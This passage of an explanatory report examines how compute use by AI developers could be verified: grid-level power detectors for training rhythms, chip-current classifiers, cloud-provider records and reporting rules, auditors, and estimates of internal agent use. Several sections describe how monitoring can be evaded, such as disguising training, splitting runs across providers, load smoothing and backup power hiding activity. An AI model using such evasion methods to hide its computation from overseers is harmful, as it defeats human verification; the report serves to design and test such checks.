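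Kimpson and colleagues then simulated 200 five-minute samples with a large training run and 200 without one for each amount of drift they tested. The detector found all the training runs when the rhythm drifted little, and 96% at the largest drift. That was within four percentage points of the best result any test could achieve on the simulated data. The simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs whose rhythm did not drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with somewhat more.

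The detector tests one five-minute sample at a time, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. A verifier could reduce this by combining samples over a whole day. A second test that does this raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At that rate, a verifier watching 1,000 buildings for a day would wrongly flag one or two.

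### What kind of meter it takes

A meter needs to take at least two readings per cycle to measure a rhythm's frequency correctly. In the simulations, the detector worked well at two or more readings per second but found only 33% of training runs at one. At two readings per second, some faster rhythms show up at the wrong frequency, but the detector can still find them there. Many meters filter out fast fluctuations to avoid this effect, and these would need about 3.4 readings per second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

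Each reading must also cover a short enough time. If a meter averages power over a full second, each reading combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, and the rhythm disappears. Detection was still 94% with a half-second average but fell to 32% with a one-second average, even when the meter reported 20 readings per second.

The requirements for recording the rhythm of training are modest. Cheerla notes that many instruments utilities use to monitor the grid report 30 or 60 readings per second. That is fast enough, and far more detailed than the yearly energy totals that official surveys collect.

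Grid operators could weaken this signal by pressing data centers to smooth their power use. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, limits data centers' power swings to 10 megawatts in a frequency range that includes the swings caused by training. A 100-megawatt training cluster whose power fell by 30% each second would swing by 30 megawatts, so its owner would probably have to smooth the load. The more owners smooth their loads, the less utilities will be able to learn about the work inside the building, and the closer to the chips a verifier would have to put its meter.

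### Simulated buildings and other regular loads

The main weakness of these results is that Kimpson and colleagues had no power readings from a real data center full of training chips. They simulated training with a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu took the model's figures from published measurements and found that its output looked similar to public power traces. They could not test it more precisely because data-center owners do not share detailed measurements.

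The simulated inference has even weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues designed it from published descriptions of how inference systems work and did not check it against measurements. They used it to set the alarm threshold, so the 1% false-alarm rate holds only if real inference behaves similarly. A verifier would have to reset the threshold for each site, using readings it knew to be free of large training runs.

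Training cycles may also be slower in real jobs than in simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements from large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated every one to tens of seconds. The detector only covers cycles up to about three seconds long. Extending its range would require longer stretches of data, which would make it harder to follow a rhythm that drifts.

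Even a correct detection shows only that something in the building has a regular cycle. Many things besides training can cause one, such as a scientific program that repeats the same calculation, inference on a large batch of stored documents, or servers that only read incoming prompts. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that came from the chip's own power management. The cycle that Dominion recorded has a similar frequency, about 0.4, so the detector might well have flagged it.

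Gravitational-wave researchers have the same difficulty with their instruments and keep lists of known false signals. A verifier could keep such a list for each building but would need access to the equipment to compile one.

The detector also cannot measure the size of a training run. If an agreement allowed small runs, the verifier would need to know how much computation a detected run involved to tell whether it was allowed. The energy total is poor evidence of the amount of computation.

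### Tests on real chips

Three studies used real hardware, though mostly one chip at a time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chip's built-in sensors, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip was doing its declared work.

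| Study | Measurement | Data | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on 9 chip models, about 117 chip-hours | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the cables of one H200, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other programs, plus 680 recordings of disguised training | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
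| Kimpson | Current in the cables of one H200, about 200,000 times a second | 62 runs over 23.4 hours, with one small AI model | All 188 hidden training episodes detected | Not tested |

Rahman and Tajdari, and separately Gargiulo and Kulp, trained software on labelled examples to distinguish training, inference and other work. The software could tell them apart because training involves more steps than inference. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as reading it once. Training then updates the model's weights, a step that Gargiulo and Kulp found especially easy to recognise. The chip briefly draws less current during the update, probably because memory speed limits it.

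The software was 98.2% accurate, but it wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. A verifier checking 100,000 chips that were all running inference would get about 3,000 false alarms at a time. The verifier could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more training. Detection is probably more accurate for whole clusters than for single chips, because training across several chips creates extra traffic between them. Rahman and Tajdari's software detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with up to eight chips.

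These figures come from tests in which each disguise was new to the software. Across the studies, deliberate disguise could cut detection to less than half of short samples, but it slowed training by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The kind that worked best against the facility-wide detector still left 87% of runs detectable within a day and needed about 93% more compute for the same result.

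#### Checking declared work instead of looking for training

Kimpson's method checks only whether the chip is doing what the operator said it would do. The verifier first records the chip's current during each kind of declared work. Software trained on those recordings then flags anything different, so nobody has to guess how an operator might disguise training.

On the test day, Kimpson mixed training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes into declared inference. The software detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, typically after about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

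The method depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. When Kimpson left out the recordings of an idle chip, the software raised false alarms almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, which a verifier would at least notice. Another incomplete set of recordings led the software to miss all 188 episodes without raising any false alarms, so a verifier would have thought everything was fine. Recordings that include some training can have the same effect. Inspectors therefore have to be present while the operator makes the recordings, and they need to test the system regularly with training they know about.

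The recordings also have to cover several days. In one test, software trained on about four minutes of inference flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An operator would also have to declare every kind of work it does. Reading prompts loads a chip so differently from writing answers that software trained only on writing answers flagged prompt reading every time. Kimpson tested one model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and does not know how well the method would work for a company that serves many models to millions of people.

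An alarm from this system means only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare. The cause could be model training, but it could also be a scientific calculation or an honest mistake. This suits compute accounting, because the verifier wants to know about all undeclared work, but inspectors must investigate every alarm to find its cause.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

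All these methods assume that training and inference are different activities. Reinforcement learning combines them, because the model's attempts at a task are inference done for training. While the model writes its attempts, the chips do the same calculations as they would for a customer, and only the later adjustment of its weights looks like training.

The writing can take most of the chips' time even though it involves fewer operations than the adjustments. Suppose the model writes each attempt once and the software uses it for one adjustment. By the estimate above, the adjustment takes three times as many operations as the writing. But a model writes its answer one piece at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. If the writing ran at 10% utilisation and the adjustment at 40% (illustrative figures), the writing would take about 57% of the chip-hours. A verifier who counted only the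 adjustments as training would miss more than half of the run's chip-hours.

Developers can also run the two parts of reinforcement learning on separate chips. The chips that write the attempts would then look as if they were serving customers, and even a perfect power reading would not reveal who the text was for. The chips that adjust the model should still show signs of training, but nobody has tested this. The simulated data centers contained no reinforcement learning, and neither did the training runs of Gargiulo and Kulp or of Kimpson.

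The nearest evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who tested workloads that mixed training with inference. Software that learned only from ordinary workloads recognised 52–60% of them as training. After it also learned from other mixed and disguised workloads, it recognised 87–100%. This suggests that software could learn to recognise reinforcement learning if researchers gave it examples, at least on chips that run both training and inference.

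An agreement that limits training would therefore have to state whether generating attempts counts as training. If it does, power readings will not be enough, and the verifier will also have to find out what the operator did with the generated text, for example by re-running samples of the declared work.

### Who would install and own the meters

The usefulness of a power reading depends on who controls the sensor. Every recent Nvidia chip has built-in power sensors, so using them costs nothing extra, but an operator who controls the chip's software can report any numbers it likes. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant sensors, signed readings and protected monitoring software, and operators couldn't simply switch on any of these today. The built-in sensors are more trustworthy when a compute provider uses them to check its customers, because a customer normally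 controls only its own programs, not the underlying machine.

A verifier-owned probe on the power cable avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the verifier would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site. Recording at Kimpson's rate would produce about 35 gigabytes per chip per day, so in a large data center a verifier would probably process the readings on the spot or monitor only a random sample of chips. Operators may also object because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, researchers have used similar physical measurements to work out the design of secret AI models.

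The facility-wide detector would be the easiest to install, since one meter can cover many chips. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier chooses, installs and owns this meter and seals it against tampering. Its few readings per second would also reveal much less about a company's models than a fast probe on every chip would.

Utilities, which are independent of the companies that build AI models, already have suitable instruments where data centers connect to the grid. But those instruments don't measure electricity that the operator generates on site, and a data center that has switched to its own backup power can look the same from the grid as one that has stopped work. Cheerla describes how data centers in the eastern United States moved about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup supplies after a single fault on July 22, 2026. A verifier relying only on grid readings might have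 concluded that a large amount of computing had stopped. To avoid that mistake, it would need its own meter on the operator's side of the backup equipment.

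## Reports from cloud providers and data-center operators

A meter at the grid connection measures how much electricity a building uses, but not whose work used it. The company that rents out the chips knows which customers used them because it bills those customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so other companies have records of most of the compute they use. A verifier could compare those records with the developers' claims.

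### What a provider knows about its customers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues worked out what compute providers can learn without reading their customers' data. They interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave.

| Record | Why providers keep it | Whether the customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
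| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses used to log in | Billing and fraud checks | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Setting up the machines and billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Keeping the cluster running | Only by making the work less efficient |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Improving the service (some providers only) | Only by making the work less efficient |
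| Code, training data, the model itself | Providers normally do not see these | Not applicable |

A provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute from billing records alone. Suppose a customer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider bills 69 million chip-hours, and the chips could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations at their theoretical peak. At 40% utilisation they would perform about 10^26. The provider can improve on this estimate by measuring how busy the chips were or how much data moved through their memory.

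How much a provider can measure depends on the contract. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines and control all the software on them, so the provider may be unable to read the chips' counters. It still runs the network between the machines and can measure their electricity use.

Customer identity is the least reliable record, because a customer can open an account through a shell company. Banks have the same problem and sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do this too, since very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

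### A training run and an inference service on file

Suppose two customers each rent 32,000 H100s for 90 days. One trains a model, and the other uses a finished model to answer questions from the public. The provider's records might look like this:

| Record | Training run | Public inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours billed | 69 million | 69 million |
| Arrangement of the chips | One cluster with a fast network | Possibly many small groups in several regions |
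| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in a pattern that repeats all day | Light between groups |
| Traffic with the internet | A large delivery of data at the start, then little | Constant small messages from many addresses |
| Power | High and fairly steady | Higher when more users are awake |

Chip-hours are the hardest figure to fake, but they are the same for both customers, so the provider has to use other records to tell them apart. Those records are less distinctive when the inference is for the developer's own use. A developer's agents can write code all night and send almost nothing to the internet, as can a model that generates practice attempts for reinforcement learning or one that summarises a large archive. A very large model may also need several servers with fast connections between them to answer one question.

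The volume of internet traffic is also a poor guide, because text takes up so little space. As an illustration, if each of the 32,000 chips wrote 1,000 tokens a second (a token is about four characters of text), the whole service would send out about 130 megabytes a second, roughly what 200 people use when streaming high-definition video. The provider would learn more from the number and timing of the connections.

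A provider could therefore report the 69 million chip-hours with confidence, but it would often have to ask the customer what they were for.

### Providers as record keepers and verifiers

Proposals to monitor rented chips grew partly out of export controls. A foreign company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent them. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks identify theirs under "know your customer" rules. Renting also gives a government finer control than selling, because a provider can cut off one customer at any time but a seller cannot take its chips back.

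The 2024 paper goes further. Heim and colleagues want providers to protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers say, and cut off those who break the rules. Keeping records is mostly passive, but verifying requires the provider to compare those records with the customer's statements:

1. The provider lists the kinds of cluster it rents out that could train a frontier model efficiently.
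2. It collects examples of known work on each kind and uses them to decide what training looks like there.
3. Before it rents out such a cluster, it confirms the customer's identity and asks what the cluster is for.
4. It compares the answer with its records and investigates if they disagree or the records are unclear.

If the law required developers to notify the government of large runs, the provider could also ask for proof of notification before giving them access to the machines.

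Most of this information would stay with the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could report to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would help a regulator enforce a specific rule, but a verifier needs totals to add up an operator's compute, even when nobody suspects a violation. One total per customer per quarter would be enough.

A customer could split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a part. For example, it could train for a month with one company, save the unfinished model and continue with another. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. A customer that uses 32,000 H100s for 30 days performs about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, but at that pace it would reach 10^26 in 90 days.

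They also argue that splitting is impractical if the threshold is just above the compute of existing models. The next generation would need about ten times as much, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. This argument is weaker for smaller increases in compute. A developer could keep a run of 2.5 × 10^26 operations under a threshold of 10^26 by splitting it among only three providers. To detect this, the providers would have to share information about their customers, which might raise problems under competition law.

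### The American attempt

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of powerful models. Until the department set its own thresholds, this requirement applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

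On January 26, 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers. It then proposed two permanent rules. The rule on cloud customers appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily journal, in January, and the reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, followed in September.

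| | Customer-identification rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who would report | Cloud companies, on foreign customers | Developers, on their own training; owners, on their own clusters |
| What would trigger a report | Knowledge that a deal could lead to the training of a large model usable in cyberattacks | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second with fast connections |
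| When | After such a deal | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |
| Legal basis | Executive Orders 13984 and 14110 | The Defense Production Act and Executive Order 14110 |

#### Reports on training runs and clusters

The reporting rule came close to compute accounting, because the government would have received both the size of a cluster and the training its users declared, and could have checked whether the two were consistent. But under the text in the Federal Register, a developer would only have had to email a short notice and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Neither the rule nor the order set out a way to check the answers. The department would have kept them confidential, so they would not have helped the public.

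The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was high. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach it. The proposal did not specify a number format, and if the department counted 8-bit operations, half as many would be enough. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example could do it in 90 days, and their owner would not have had to report the cluster. The developer would still have had to report the run, but the government would have had no cluster report to compare it with.

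#### Reports on foreign customers

Only the customer rule would have required one company to report on another. Cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer or had substantial control over it. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers only.

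A provider that knew of a foreign customer's large training run would have had to report it. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that knowledge included being aware of a high probability of such a run, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look. According to the news site FedScoop, the reports would have included the customer's name, address, phone number and internet address. These details would help investigators find the customer, but a verifier would also need the number of chip-hours.

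The rule would not have applied to OpenAI's use of Microsoft's data centers or to Anthropic's use of Amazon's, because both developers are American. It also left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. The department had asked for comments on whether outside auditors should check that providers complied.

#### The revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the department had made either rule final. This removed the order that the reporting rule was meant to carry out. The customer rule kept part of its legal basis because it also rested on Executive Order 13984, which dates from the last days of Trump's first term and concerns foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still described the customer rule as a proposal.

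### Confidentiality, cost and customers who leave

Any new attempt at these rules would bring back many of the same arguments, most obviously the one about confidentiality. Chip-hours are valuable commercial information, and a rival who learned that a developer had reserved 100,000 chips from June to August could guess when its next model would appear. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already collect this data for billing and can keep most of it to themselves. Privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more than companies, and these customers are large companies.

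The reply is less convincing when the reader is a foreign government. In 2022 the United States used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services if told to. A European developer might reasonably worry that an American provider would have to reveal the developer's plans to Washington. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the government of the customer's country, which would share some of the information. That could work between allies, but it would fail if the customer's government wanted to hide the work.

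The cost of compliance depends mainly on how many customers a rule covers. The Commerce Department estimated that its reporting rule would apply to at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, about two and a half full-time jobs. That labor would cost far less than a frontier training run. The customer rule was much broader, covering even services that speed up websites. Heim and colleagues, who note that critics considered the broad checks ineffective against hackers and bad for American providers' business, limit their own proposal to customers who could train or run frontier models. Even so, small providers might find the checks harder to carry out than Amazon or Microsoft would, which could strengthen the largest companies.

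Customers might also move to providers in countries that require no reports, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to move. Heim and colleagues point out that few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier model. The United States and its allies could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that do not monitor their providers, just as banks in countries that ignore money-laundering rules risk losing access to the American financial system. Such restrictions could have serious drawbacks, since American chip makers would lose sales and China would have more reason to build its own chips. They also would not affect chips that smugglers had already delivered.

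### Who has to report in December 2026

Compute providers in the United States, the European Union and China appear to have no general duty to report their customers' training runs.

American federal policy now relies mostly on voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a June 2026 presidential order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. That scrutiny does not cover computing records.

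Export controls still affect some cloud customers. When the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025, it warned that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies may need a licence. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, this applies if the provider knows that the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider applying for a licence would disclose a customer to the government, but most training would not require one.

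California came closest to imposing a duty on providers when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a model it covered, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on developers.

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model. A provider that offers a model in the European market must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. It must also document the training compute and show the figures to the AI Office on request. European officials therefore get figures on models and, from energy reports, on data centers, but not the cloud providers' records that would connect them.

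China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to assess and register services offered to the public that could influence opinion. The rules do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, and they do not require cloud companies to report training runs. The Chinese government could probably still obtain records of those runs under the 2017 intelligence law, but outsiders could not.

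### Providers with a stake in the claim

Even with a reporting duty, a provider's figures would be an independent check only if the provider had no reason to support a false claim. Google and Meta run their own data centers, so each is both provider and developer. Heim and colleagues think such companies should have the same duties as any other provider, which would oblige them to keep records but would not make those records independent. Google also designs many of its own AI chips, so a verifier who wanted an outside count of those would have to get it from the manufacturers.

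Other developers have close financial ties to their suppliers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024 over competition concerns. A provider that has invested in a developer gains when the developer's next model succeeds, so it has a motive to help the developer hide a run. It also earns money from the chip-hours and may fear losing a large customer to a rival that discloses less.

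Reporting false figures would be risky for the provider, though, because it would have to explain the missing chip-hours in its own accounts or disguise the payments as something else. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 69 million chip-hours would bring in $138 million. A small cloud company would struggle to hide that much revenue from its auditors, but it would be a minor item for Microsoft or Amazon.

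Some providers have less incentive to defend their customers. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose own AI business competes with Anthropic's. SpaceX has little reason beyond the rent to protect Anthropic's reputation, so its confirmation of Anthropic's account would be more credible. But a competitor could also exaggerate, and Anthropic may not want a rival to study its usage closely.

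Heim and colleagues recommend more scrutiny where the developer and the provider are linked, including inspections by the regulator, protection for whistleblowers and rules that keep the two companies at arm's length. They also suggest licensing providers, so that a provider that lied could lose its license, and using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. These measures would require new legislation in the United States, because existing powers let the government collect information about industry but give it no clear way to check that information.

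### Landlords, lenders, insurers and auditors

Other companies keep records of the same chips and buildings for their own reasons. These companies do not see what the chips compute, but if a provider and a developer agreed on a false account, it would have to match these records too.

| Party | What its records would normally cover | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord that runs the building | Power and cooling supplied to each tenant | Which chips the tenant installed |
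| Lender | Chips pledged as security, and the rental contracts that will repay the loan | Chips that the owner bought with its own cash |
| Insurer | Equipment at each insured site and its value | Uninsured sites, and who uses the equipment |
| Financial auditor | Purchases, rental payments and revenue | Details too small to matter to investors |

A data-center landlord's records would be especially useful because they allow a check against physical limits such as power. Suppose a cloud company reported 20,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in a rented building. By Epoch AI's figures, these need about 42 megawatts for all the computing equipment. If the landlord was supplying 100 megawatts, enough for about 48,000 chips, the cloud company would need to explain the difference. The landlord depends on its tenant for rent, but it has no stake in the developer's models.

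Lenders know most about companies that borrow heavily to buy chips. These borrowers want to list every chip because the chips secure the loan. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, a company that wanted to keep 32,000 chips off the list would have to find about $960 million elsewhere. The largest technology companies could pay that from their own cash, so lenders' records are least useful for the same companies whose provider reports are least independent.

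An insurer may send engineers to inspect a site before covering it, and an owner who leaves chips off the policy risks not being compensated if a fire destroys them. But large companies can choose to bear that risk themselves.

Financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm its balance rather than rely on the client's own figure. With a developer's permission, an AI auditor could likewise ask each of the developer's compute providers how many chip-hours it had billed. The permission would remove much of the confidentiality problem, and no new law would be needed. The developer might leave a provider off its list, so the auditor would also have to search the developer's payments for cloud companies it had not mentioned. This method would not work for chips the developer owns, so the auditor would have to inspect the data centers and the software that assigns work to those chips.

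### The White House accord's external auditor

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of overseeing this work.

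The accord does not promise the outside auditor any compute records. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". None of the four commitments mentions chips, compute or the amount of internal use. An auditor might look at records of a model's activity inside the company, because the companies also promised to stop their models from hacking into other systems. But an auditor could find that the safeguards worked on the models it examined without learning that the company was training another one.

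The companies also have a lot of freedom to choose and instruct their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could decide to include compute records. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its commitments will later become law.

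A company can choose to give outsiders more than this, as Anthropic did when it showed METR's inspectors data on its compute. An auditor working under the accord would depend on the same goodwill. It would also need help from companies that did not sign, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google was the only one of the largest cloud companies to sign.

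## Estimating how much AI a company runs for itself

Compute providers know how many chip-hours a developer rented, but usually not what the developer did with them. An outsider who wants to know how much AI a company runs for its own work has to subtract:

internal inference = total compute − training and experiments − inference for customers

This resembles the subtraction used to find the unexplained remainder, but here the company has declared nothing and nobody has checked anything. An outsider has to estimate all three amounts on the right-hand side from company accounts, press reports and prices.

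### What company accounts contain

The best figures so far come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Companies must publish this document before they sell shares to the American public and are legally liable for false statements in it, so its totals are more reliable than the leaks that analysts used before.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, which Anthropic does not report separately.

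Older estimates, mostly from press reports, have the same gap:

| Company and period | Total compute | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $1.8 billion | About $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion, plus up to $0.64 billion for free access | At least $5.93 billion |

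For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI started from a report that the company kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers. The other 60% is the $2.7 billion in the table. The same report put training at $4.1 billion. These two amounts add up to Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, so subtracting them leaves nothing for internal use. Anthropic's staff used Claude in 2025, but the figures had only two categories, and one of them included the cost of that use.

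An outsider therefore needs a separate estimate of the compute used for training and experiments, which is the hardest amount to find. Epoch AI used press reports to put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at roughly $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or only 10% of that total. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, basic research and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Generating synthetic data is inference, so the research total that an outsider would subtract already includes some internal inference.

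### How accurate each estimate is

#### Total compute

Anthropic's accounts give the total in dollars, so an outsider needs a rental price to estimate the number of chips. For the whole half-year, $8.95 billion would have rented about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at $1.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, or about 1 million at $2. Anthropic rents chips designed by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD under separate contracts, and it has not published how much of each it uses.

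Differences in chip prices can also distort the shares. Suppose, as an illustration, that Anthropic served customers on chips costing $1 per H100-equivalent-hour and did everything else on chips costing $2. Serving customers took 27% of spending, but would then have taken 42% of the chip-hours.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 from its electricity capacity. The central estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. The main input was a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI is a rival, so its figure may be unreliable. Reported cloud spending suggests a much lower ratio, about 42% for 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but outsiders have not resolved the difference.

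The two methods agree much better for OpenAI, which has published its own power figures. For the end of 2025, the electricity method gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the spending method gives 1.64 million, still a difference of 100,000. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 and 506,000 respectively.

#### Inference for customers

The compute used to serve customers is easier to estimate. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), while individuals can pay a fixed monthly fee. An outsider can divide revenue by price to get tokens, then divide tokens per second by the speed of a chip to get the number of chips. If Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 had come in at an average of $5 per million tokens, customers would have used about 3.3 quadrillion tokens, or 208 million a second.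 Serving them would take 208,000 chips at 1,000 tokens per second per chip, or 417,000 at 500. These prices and speeds are illustrative, and outsiders know neither well. The average price is uncertain because large customers negotiate discounts and a subscriber who pays a fixed fee might use a lot or almost nothing.

Some companies publish token counts, so estimating their compute doesn't require a price. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. That is roughly 500 million a second, which would take 500,000 chips at 1,000 tokens per second each, or a million chips at 500. Such a count combines input tokens with output tokens, which take much more compute, and doesn't separate large models from small ones.

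Analysts also have to decide who counts as a customer. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's costs in January in *Can AI companies become profitable?* In March they raised their figure for inference after receiving new information, and took the cost of serving free users out of the marketing budget. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks that including or excluding this use could change its estimates of a developer's compute by 10–25%.

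#### Training and experiments

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute used in a final training run from the size of the model and the amount of data. They have no comparable method for experiments, which a company has no reason to announce and which might use ten chips or ten thousand. The 10% figure for OpenAI's final training runs is an Epoch AI estimate and covers one company in one year. As reinforcement learning has grown, more of the compute that companies call training has become inference.

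### Adding up the errors

The first half of 2026 is the best case for the method because Anthropic's filing makes the total reliable, at least in dollars. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion without free users and at most $3.02 billion with them. That leaves between $5.93 billion and $6.57 billion of the $8.95 billion total for everything else.

Now suppose that an outsider somehow estimated training and experiments at $5.5 billion, with an error of 20% either way. That would be a good estimate by the standards of this field. The remainder for internal inference is $0.75 billion. The errors are $0.32 billion and $1.1 billion, and if they are independent, the usual rule is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

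√(0.32² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.15

So internal inference would be $0.75 billion, give or take $1.15 billion. That range includes zero and even negative amounts, which are impossible. If the errors all made this estimate too low, internal inference could be as high as $2.2 billion.

The arithmetic at least gives an upper limit. At $1.50 per chip-hour, $6.57 billion buys the continuous use of about a million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic cannot have used more than that for internal inference. But a million chips is a very high limit, as the company's own count of its agents shows.

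### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and reading the results. The count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

How many chips do 30,000 agents need? Many agents can share a chip, because each one spends much of its time waiting for a program to finish. Assume that an agent needs between 0.1 and 1 H100-equivalent on average. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, the whole group then needs:

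| | 0.1 chips per agent | 1 chip per agent |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Power | 3 megawatts | 30 megawatts |
| Share of a 1-gigawatt fleet | 0.3% | 3% |
| Rent for six months at $1.50 per chip-hour | About $20 million | About $200 million |

The errors above are larger than those numbers. Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic's total compute is about 875,000 chips wide, which is 29 times the higher figure and 290 times the lower one. The uncertainty about Anthropic's spending on free users is as much as $640 million, more than three times the most that the agents would have cost in half a year. To find 30,000 chips by subtraction, an outsider would have to know the cost of training and experiments to within 3 or 4%.

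#### Checking the assumption

When someone publishes measured serving speeds for Anthropic's models, those speeds should replace the range of 0.1 to 1. Until then, there are two rough checks.
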